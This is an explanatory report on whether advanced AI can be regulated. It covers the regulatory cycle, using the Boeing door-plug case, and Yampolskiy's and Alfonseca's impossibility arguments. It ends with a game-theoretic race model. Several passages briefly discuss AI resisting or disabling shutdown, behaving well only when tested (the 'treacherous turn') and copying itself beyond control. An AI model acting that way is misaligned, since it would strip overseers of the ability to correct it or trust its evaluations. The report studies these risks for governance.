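# Whether advanced AI can still be regulated when states and companies are racing to build it

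## What regulating AI involves, and two reasons it might fail

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means setting binding rules on how people build, sell and use AI systems, and making companies follow them. Governments already apply such rules to many ordinary AI products. The most capable systems are harder to regulate. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build them.

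People doubt that advanced AI can be regulated for two main reasons. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think governments can regulate AI that is less capable than people, but that no regulation could govern AI that equals or surpasses them. Others think workable rules exist but that rivalry is the obstacle, because no state or company will accept a limit that doesn't also bind its competitors. People often raise both doubts together, but either could be true without the other.

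### The four steps of regulation

A working system of regulation sets a standard, checks whether companies comply, traces a breach to someone, and then corrects the fault or punishes whoever is responsible. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* gives nearly the same list for control systems of every kind: a goal, some way of monitoring, and an action that brings behaviour back towards the goal. This list has no separate step for tracing a breach because it also covers systems such as a thermostat, which controls only one heater. Law needs that step, since a regulator must know who is responsible before it can fine them.

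Aviation regulation has all four, but they can still fail. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit doorway, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The standard was clear, since Boeing's own procedures required a record whenever factory workers removed a part and allowed only certain technicians to open or close a door plug.

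Checks failed at both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates such accidents, workers in Renton, Washington, opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets and filed no record of it. As a result, no inspector looked at the closed plug, which was missing four bolts. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated faults in the same parts-removal process. When the FAA examined Boeing more closely after the accident, the company failed 33 of 89 product audits, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems,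 FAA audit finds* (2024).

Investigators had more success tracing the breach, linking the missing bolts to one factory, one repair job and two consecutive days. They never learned which worker had put the panel back (Michigan Public, 2025), but this mattered little because the company could be held legally responsible.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident and soon froze the expansion of 737 MAX production, as its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records. It did not propose fines until September 2025, when it sought $3,139,319, the most that the statute allowed, for hundreds of quality violations and for pressure on an employee to sign off an aircraft that did not meet the standards (FAA, 2025). Boeing paid, according to Daleo, in *Boeing Quietly Paid $3.1M Fine Related to 2024 Door Plug Incident*. The fine was small for a company of that size, and the grounding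 and the freeze on expansion probably did more to make Boeing take the problems seriously.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines in a similar way, by licensing products, inspecting and taking enforcement action. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) offers this as a parallel for AI. None of these regimes catches every breach. Scott notes that monitoring is often incomplete and enforcement patchy, and that officials frequently negotiate with companies instead of punishing them. So the fact that some breaches would be missed is a poor argument against regulating AI. Aviation regulation works despite such gaps because the regulator can still ground the fleet and tighten procedures after an accident like the one over Portland. People disagree about whether anyone could still respond like this after a failure of very advanced AI.

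Proposals for AI follow the same template. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that standards help only as far as companies comply with them. They described three ways governments could get companies to comply: encouraging voluntary certification, giving regulators power to detect and penalise breaches, and requiring a licence to develop or release the most capable models. They thought voluntary schemes alone would probably not be enough.

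AI differs most visibly from aircraft when it comes to tracing a breach. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing or placing orders on its own, is not a legal person, so somebody has to connect its actions to a human or a company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes doing this through "identity binding". For example, an agent that makes internet phone calls could carry the identity of the person who controls it. Tracing is harder when several agents and tools are involved. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one agent that passes a job to a second, which uses an outside tool that fetches sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but nothing about the first agent. Working out who caused an outcome in such a chain "remains largely open". *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents a protocol that may close part of this gap by using planted markers,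 called canaries, to trace a misbehaving agent to the customer account behind it. The protocol covers models that run on a vendor's servers, but if someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it at home, investigators have no vendor to ask.

### Levels of capability

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field.

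Since September 2026 the last of these words has also had an official meaning in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on 29 September, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch. The order takes its definition from an existing statute on AI. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This includes a film-recommendation program. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change any statute or the reach of federal law. That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft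 a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

The industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the White House "Super Intelligence", which helps a little to distinguish the two meanings, but the confusion still has practical consequences. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant systems beyond human ability. Under the White House's definition, his ban would outlaw spam filters. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the older term, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new one for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

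The leading AI systems of December 2026 do not fit neatly into any of these levels. They have solved famous mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they are still worse than good professionals at open-ended research, where they tend to settle for a first attempt and miss which of their findings matter. Researchers call this kind of profile jagged. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) described the same pattern, finding AI systems narrower than well-educated people overall but far ahead of them on some tasks. Its scores, for GPT-4 and GPT-5, are out of date, but the unevenness remains.

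This is a problem for any law that would apply at "human level", such as a statute forbidding companies to train human-level AI without a licence. *A Definition of AGI* sets the line at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% with test batteries that psychologists use on people. A system with one serious weakness, such as in long-term memory, scores below 100% however well it does elsewhere. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. A law could then set the line at beating the median person on all ten, reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, or matching the best person in the sample on each. A developer might cross these three lines years apart.

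Test scores also leave out things a regulator would want to know. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival families of AGI definitions, notes that psychological definitions exclude the capacity to act autonomously and do not settle whether a performance counts if a person had to prompt the system to produce it. The overall score also may not reflect how dangerous a model is, because a model could fail the test on memory and still surpass every human expert at breaking into computers.

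A law can refer to something easier to count, such as the compute (processing power) used to train a model, but compute is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. The same difficulty affects the claim that AI is governable below human level and ungovernable above it. If systems surpass people in one field at a time, we can't tell from this claim when regulation would stop working unless we know which fields matter.

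### Technical and political infeasibility

Regulating a certain kind of AI system is technically infeasible if no regulator could govern it, however well states cooperated. It is politically infeasible if workable rules exist but rivals will not adopt or keep them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a rule would still fail if every government and company sincerely agreed to it. If it would, the problem is technical.

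A rule might require every developer to wait three months between finishing a frontier model and releasing it, so that outside testers can examine it. Inspectors with access to a company's records could check the dates, so the rule fails only for political reasons. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival would fall behind if it waited alone. Each developer might be willing to wait if all the others did, but still refuse to go first. This pressure to give up safety for speed is called race dynamics, and researchers have modelled it mathematically.

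A treaty might require developers to trace every harmful act by a group of cooperating agents to the person who set it off. Even if every state signed it and meant to comply, investigators would still face the broken logs that *Auditable Agents* describes, so the rule would fail for technical reasons. This is a mild case of technical infeasibility, because better engineering may well fix the logs. In the full sense, technical infeasibility means that for some systems no amount of engineering would ever be enough. That is a much stronger claim, and a list of unsolved problems does not establish it.

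So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. If a legislature votes down an AI bill, the vote is evidence about its willingness to regulate but not about whether the bill would have worked. If the dialogue on superintelligence that the United States and China opened in 2026 collapsed, regulation would look less politically feasible, but the collapse would not affect the technical claim. Likewise, a proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would not show that states are unwilling to try. Laws already in force do not refute the technical claim, since the systems they govern are not yet superintelligent.

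Public argument seldom keeps to this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whom Giella quotes, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human work. This is a technical worry, and by saying "unconstrained" he leaves open that constraints might help. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Becoming ungovernable* (2023), gives two reasons to doubt that AI regulation is feasible: regulators cannot foresee what AI will do, and politicians will set priorities that protect themselves and their supporters. Neither reason shows that regulation is infeasible. Aircraft regulators could not foresee everything either, and they revise their rules after accidents. Self-serving politicians are a domestic problem that would exist even if the country had no rivals.

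The two kinds of failure can still be linked as cause and effect. A state that cannot verify that its rival is keeping an agreement has good reason not to sign one. Its political refusal may then have a technical cause, and better inspection tools might do more than another round of diplomacy. Even if nobody could govern a superintelligence once it existed, that would not show that a ban on building one must fail, because the ban would apply to companies and their staff, whom governments know how to inspect and punish.

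### The pace of law and the pace of AI

Both difficulties get worse as AI develops faster. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Union adopted it in 2024; ChatGPT was released in between. Enforcement can be slow even when the law is old and the regulator is experienced. The NTSB took more than seventeen months to determine the probable cause of the door-plug accident, and the FAA proposed its fines three months later. Leading AI developers replace their best models several times in that much time.

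On the technical side, this means that a standard written for one generation of models will often be applied to a later one. Tests become outdated, and investigators may reach a finding about a system that its maker has already withdrawn. On the political side, delay becomes riskier as leads shrink. A company two months ahead could lose its lead during a three-month review that a company two years ahead could accept. A state that binds its own developers during long negotiations may see a rival release several new models before anyone signs. Recursive self-improvement would further shorten the interval between models, while parliaments would still work at their usual pace.

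The FAA grounded the 737s in one day because Congress had long since given it the power to do so. A legislature could give an AI regulator similar standing powers and let it revise the detailed standards as models change. But the FAA also knew where the 171 aircraft were, and their owners could not copy them. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it has no comparable way to recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

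## The argument that superintelligence cannot be governed

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has probably made the most detailed case that nobody could govern a superintelligence. He set it out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and revised it for a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He brought the argument to a wider audience in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The headline of *Lawless superintelligence* (2024), a news article about the book, included the words "zero evidence that AI can be controlled".

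Yampolskiy asks whether people can benefit from an intelligence superior to their own while staying safely in control of it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a method that worked there would also work on easier cases. He concludes that the search for a safe design will fail because none exists. Even if he is right, easier cases may still be manageable, and he leaves those to future work. Other doubters claim less, and *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) warns only that regulating a superintelligence "might become extraordinarily challenging".

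"Impossible" can mean that a proof rules something out under stated assumptions, or only that the speaker can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy takes this distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, and says he means the first. Technical infeasibility also requires a proof, so his case depends on what the proofs establish.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it has judged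 that exercise would do the passenger good.

He argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. He considers explicit control unsafe because people give bad orders, and he thinks it is also incomplete. His proof uses the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and an AI that disobeys it hasn't done as it was told either. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Kurt Gödel's use of self-reference to show that some mathematical statements can't be proved.

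With delegated control, the AI is in charge. Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He argues that such an AI would serve this improved humanity, whose values people alive today might reject, so it would be outside their control even if it worked exactly as designed. Implicit and aligned control fall in between and trade some safety for some control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the argument published in Daily Philosophy, he concludes that humanity "can either be protected or respected, but not both".

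The "Disobey!" paradox is sound but shows very little, because no soldier could carry out that order either, and armies still function. Yampolskiy himself has rated the result modestly. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) rate how firmly several dozen theorems and conjectures are established. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions".

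The trade-off between safety and control is a more serious point, but it counts against regulation only if regulation needs complete safety and complete control. A transport regulator would presumably choose implicit control for the car. Few people would call that car ungovernable because the passenger gave up a few seconds of control for a good deal of safety.

### Unpredictable, unverifiable and unexplainable

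Yampolskiy makes three further claims about advanced AI. Each claim, if true, would undermine a different step of regulation, though he doesn't discuss these steps himself.

Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Unpredictability would make it harder to set standards, because a regulator who can't foresee what a system might do will struggle to list what it must not do.

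But the proof only rules out predicting everything, and a regulator needs much less. A chess player can't predict the next move of a program that always beats her, but she can predict that the move will be legal and that she will lose. Yampolskiy's earlier paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a remark about this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Regulators can likewise set standards for outcomes. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of a rule requiring a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" from self-driving cars, and proposes that governments license private regulators to work out how to achieve it. This approach works when the regulator can name the bad outcomes in advance and society can survive a few of them.

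Unverifiability would make compliance harder to check. Any verifier of software, whether a program or a person, would itself need to be verified, and so on without end. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) concludes that more computing power can raise confidence in a result but never to 100%. A related problem arises if each generation of AI is expected to certify the next. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, describes an AI that must design a more capable successor but acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness, and the older AI runs into contradictions if it tries to prove that the more powerful one is reliable. The theorem rules out such a proof, but engineers could still test the successor and find that it behaves well.

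Unexplainability would make a breach harder to trace. Yampolskiy holds that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation is both fully accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. Investigators might then be unable to trace the causes of a breach back to their start, which the NTSB could do with Boeing's door plug. The law could still hold someone responsible, because a system that can't be explained can still have a known owner. But investigators would lose the means to decide whether the owner was careless and what the owner should fix.

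The last step, correction, would be harder if people could no longer switch a system off. A system can't achieve its goal while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Yampolskiy reviews research suggesting that advanced systems might disable the switch. This danger is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable, and Brcic and Yampolskiy list it as unproved. They also list unexplainability as unproved. They list unpredictability as proved, but question the definition of "superhuman". Of these four claims, they mark only unverifiability as proved without qualification.

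### Which systems escape

Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that people can remain in control of systems less intelligent than themselves but will lose that ability once the systems become smarter. People often cite him for the broader view that governments can regulate AI until it reaches human level. But his 2020 claim is about control, and he doesn't say there that governments could write or enforce good rules for weaker AI.

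He gives a second reason why some systems are safe, and it draws the line between safe and unsafe systems in a different place. A narrow system has a finite number of choices, so its designers could in theory find and counter every bad one, whereas a general system has infinitely many. His example is a tic-tac-toe program. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a programmer could check the program's move in each. None of the claims above apply to this program, because anyone can predict, verify and explain what it does and switch it off.

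The two tests give different results for many real systems. An early chatbot was less intelligent than its users but could answer questions on any subject, so it was controllable on the first test and not on the second. A chess program beats every human player but only plays chess, so its results are reversed. Yampolskiy now seems to care more about generality. On the podcast *The Great Simplification* (2026), he said that the world should not build general superintelligence and should get the benefits from systems that are superintelligent in one narrow field. He told University of Louisville's *Q&A* that narrow systems, such as one that develops a drug or drives a car, could supply most of what people want from AI. On this view, many AI systems that surpass people would remain controllable.

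The contrast between finite and infinite choices is also weaker than it looks. Chess has a finite number of positions, but far too many for anyone to check. A language model also has a finite number of possible inputs, because their length is limited and its vocabulary is fixed. The tic-tac-toe program is safe because it is small enough to check. The size of the systems people can check changes as their tools improve, and the argument gives no reason to think the limit falls exactly at human level.

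### The halting-problem proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a separate argument from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they argue that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligence is about to do harm. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite. The first program's prediction would then be wrong.

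Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program R and any input D, Harm(R, D) always finishes. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
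3. Running T hurts nobody, because it is pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm(T, I) harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE if and only if T halts on I.
5. The harm-checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

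For example, suppose T searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that there is no such number. A program that runs T and then releases a poison is deadly only if Goldbach was wrong, because otherwise the search never ends. To classify the program correctly, the harm-checker would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

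To extend this result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Predicting the machine would then mean predicting arbitrary programs. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, and conclude that this is incomputable.

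### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, and a regulator would only have to assess particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that Turing's result doesn't prevent an algorithm from solving the halting problem for some inputs.

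No general method exists for deciding whether Turing machines of all sizes will stop, and the difficulty grows without limit as the machines get larger, but people can still settle some particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with just five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, mathematicians believed that about 40 other five-state machines never stop but hadn't proved it. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof.

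Developers could also build systems that are easier to check. CSER points out that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines. If a system cuts off every subroutine after a million steps, the trick with HaltHarm no longer works, because a checker can run the subroutine for that long and see whether it finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They grant that engineers have formally verified restricted classes of program, for uses such as train scheduling, but they doubt that such restrictions could be kept in a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

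Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could in theory design an AI to be safe, but he argues that they probably won't. A leading machine-learning conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most 100, so he estimates that about 1% of researchers were concerned with safety. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he says, the chance that one of them would build the first general AI is about 9%. That leaves a 91% chance that it would be "arbitrary" rather than designed to be safe, and the theorem would then apply.

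Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build anything. More importantly, the calculation changes his claim into one about a problem that regulators might be able to solve. If the obstacle is that most developers don't bother to make their systems checkable, a law could require them to.

A perfect checker must never pass a harmful program and never reject a harmless one. If the checker may wrongly reject some harmless programs, the impossibility no longer applies, since it can refuse everything it can't prove safe. Medicines regulators do something similar when they turn down a drug for lack of evidence, and they no doubt refuse some good drugs. Strict checking therefore loses some benefits, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could pass such a check and still be useful.

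The theorem also applies to ordinary software, so if it proved that superintelligence is ungovernable, it would prove the same of ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people use their phones every day and this hasn't happened. They add that it isn't obvious whether this practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do, which the halting problem doesn't cover.

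Strictly speaking, the halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps with no new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This doesn't help in practice, because even for a thousand bits the number of steps is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The practical obstacle to checking a large AI system is its size and complexity, an obstacle that better tools and simpler designs might reduce.

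### How much risk a regulator can accept

Regulators don't require proof that nothing will ever go wrong. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft knowing that some will crash. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a harm-checker's error rate could at best be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Taken literally, this allows any tolerance a regulator might choose, including one in a billion. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise find that deductive impossibility results of this kind rule out only 100% guarantees. Haider accepts that complete control is impossible and concludes that researchers should instead work on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour.

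Yampolskiy argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that a person whose account is hacked can get a new password, but that with superintelligence "you only get one chance". The system would have to work on the first try and keep working for a hundred years.

This argument is better than the proofs. Small risks add up over time, so a system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year has an almost 10% chance over a century. The aviation model also relies on learning from accidents, and regulators can't learn from an accident that nobody survives. These points support a very strict standard, but they don't show that no system could meet it.

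It would be hard to find out whether a system met this standard. A common statistical rule says that if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. If a system behaved well only when it was being tested, the results would not show how often it fails in real use. Yampolskiy raises this possibility, known as the "treacherous turn". Neither he nor anyone else has proved that testers could never detect such behaviour, but no one has a reliable method for detecting it.

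### Oversight across a gap in ability

Many of these arguments rest on a comparison between less and more intelligent agents. Yampolskiy sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He observes that babies get their parents to look after them but aren't in charge. He also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which is roughly that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

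In the theorem, "regulator" means a control device such as a thermostat, not a government agency. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that the theorem covers only optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. Government agencies already oversee companies whose engineers know far more about their products than officials do. Whether agencies could oversee superintelligence depends on how wide that gap in knowledge can become before oversight stops working.

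*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, April 2026) takes up almost the same question from the opposite direction. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that holds some limited authority over people, such as checking whether states are keeping a treaty, under a constitution that lets people overrule it. He assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Rost argues that theories of government rest on the assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, so citizens can follow their rulers' reasons, judge the results and object.

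Rost sets six requirements for such an authority. It should be legitimate and accountable, accept correction, leave people free of domination, stay within its proper scope and be able to fail without bringing down the rest of the system. He finds that any version of the arrangement would fail four of them. Better institutions might fix the problems of scope and resilience. He thinks legitimacy and domination need new political theory, because existing theories don't explain what it means to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasoning. He considers the difficulties with accountability and correction mainly technical, so research might remove them.

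Rost's finding about accountability is the most useful for regulation. An institution is accountable when overseers can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. With a central bank, these three powers work independently. If the bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor or appoint a different one. But all three depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's performance for themselves, which legislators can do with the help of economists. Rost argues that if overseers lose this ability, all three powers weaken together.

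He says the same pattern applies wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for interpreting the system improve. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB could work out what Boeing and the FAA had missed because its investigators understood aircraft structures. With a superintelligence, the company's safety staff, the regulator and the accident investigators might all be wrong for the same reason. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Evaluators inside AI companies get a closer look than outsiders, but they still have to understand what they see.

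The outlook is better for ordinary regulation than for Rost's imagined AI authority, for two reasons. A government can fine a company or close it down without understanding its model, so at least one kind of sanction remains available. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet read because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Better tools would solve the first problem. Only the second would be technical infeasibility in the full sense, and he expects it of a superintelligence because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

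### Rules for developers

Law mostly regulates people and companies rather than the things they make. Rules for AI can do the same, and can apply before a dangerous system exists. A government could require developers to limit the compute they use, protect their models against theft, or stop training when tests show a specified ability. An inspector doesn't need to predict everything a model will do to check whether the company ran the tests.

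Generality is hard to define in a statute, so *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests that lawmakers could regulate human-level AI through the capabilities that might lead to it, which seem easier to define. Some proposals go further and would forbid building superhuman AI altogether. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would do this with hard caps on computation.

Yampolskiy largely agrees. He ended his 2020 paper by recommending that governments consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. By 2026 he wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence, according to The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*. These proposals depend on governments being able to control the companies that build AI. So he thinks regulation can be useful, but that it has to come before a superintelligence is running.

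Regulating developers has limits too. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, note that in many fields governments can require designers to take reasonable steps to make a product behave as society demands. In machine learning, however, designers write a learning procedure, and the computer produces the final program from data. Hadfield and Clark trace the whole governance problem to the gap between what designers intend and what the system does. A duty to take reasonable steps achieves little if nobody knows which steps are enough. Recursive self-improvement would make this worse, because the company would still be liable but its staff might no longer understand what they were building.

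Rules for superintelligence have to work before a system copies itself beyond its maker's control, because fining the company afterward won't bring the system back. They also have to cover every company that could build such a system. A government can inspect the developers on its own territory, but it can't make a rival government inspect its own.

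## A mathematical model of an AI race

Strict rules at home can leave a developer behind a rival whose government imposes none. How much safety the competitors give up depends on how close they are in the race, how many there are and how badly each wants to avoid losing. Researchers still build on a short model of these factors from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model is based on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

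The model assumes that any team can make its AI safe if it is willing to work more slowly. It therefore addresses only the political claim, not the claim that nobody could govern a superintelligence.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

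Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of e is how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be, divided by how bad it thinks a disaster would be. A government that considers disaster ten times as bad as defeat has an e of 0.1, however much it dislikes the other side.

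The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
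|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. But extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Under those conditions, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

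Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop some precautions. Without any information about capabilities, it could only guess whether doing so would change the result.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's choice follows in five steps:

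1. If the leader's safety level is s, its rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ.
2. By going just below that, the rival wins and can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ.
3. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e).
4. So the rival undercuts the leader when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it stops at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

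The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). Armstrong and colleagues state the same result for the top two teams in a field of any size. When μ is less than e, they give the average risk for n teams as 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). The derivation above gives the same value for two teams, 1 − μ/(3e), because the average gap between two random capabilities is μ/3.

The leader uses its lead to be safer. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it can choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. Once e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

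### A safety floor on one team or on both

A safety floor is a minimum level of precaution that a rule imposes. Armstrong and colleagues don't model such rules, so the figures in this part are this report's own calculations, with the lead fixed at 0.3 and e at 1.

Suppose both teams must have a safety level of at least 0.5. The rival can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 and still finish first. The risk falls from 70% to 20%.

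Now suppose that the floor binds only the leader. At a safety level of 0.5, the leader loses to any rival whose level is below 0.2. The rival goes just under 0.2 and wins, and the risk rises to about 80%. Other floors give these results:

| Floor | Risk if it binds both teams | Risk if it binds only the leader | Winner if it binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 70% | Leader |
| 0.4 | 30% | 90% | Rival |
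| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | Rival |
| 0.6 | 10% | 70% | Rival |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% | Rival |
| 1.0 | 0% | 30% | Rival |

A one-sided floor no higher than the lead changes nothing, because the leader would be that careful anyway. A floor between 0.3 and 0.6 raises the risk, most of all just above 0.3, where the rival can win only by taking almost no precautions. With a floor above 0.6, the rival still wins but can be fairly careful, so the risk is lower than with no rule. A government might accept that result if it cared only about preventing disaster, but not if it cared about winning.

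The shared floor works by restraining the rival. The leader ends up at 0.8, well above the minimum, so a floor on the rival alone would have had the same effect. If a government can regulate only its own developers and they are ahead, it therefore has no power over the rival, the team that matters most.

Getting the rival to agree is also hard when enmity is high. With e = 1, the rival's payoff is zero whether the leader wins recklessly or carefully, so it gains nothing by accepting the floor. A less hostile rival, with e = 0.5, would have some reason to sign, because the shared floor would raise the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.8 and the rival's payoff from 0.3 to 0.4.

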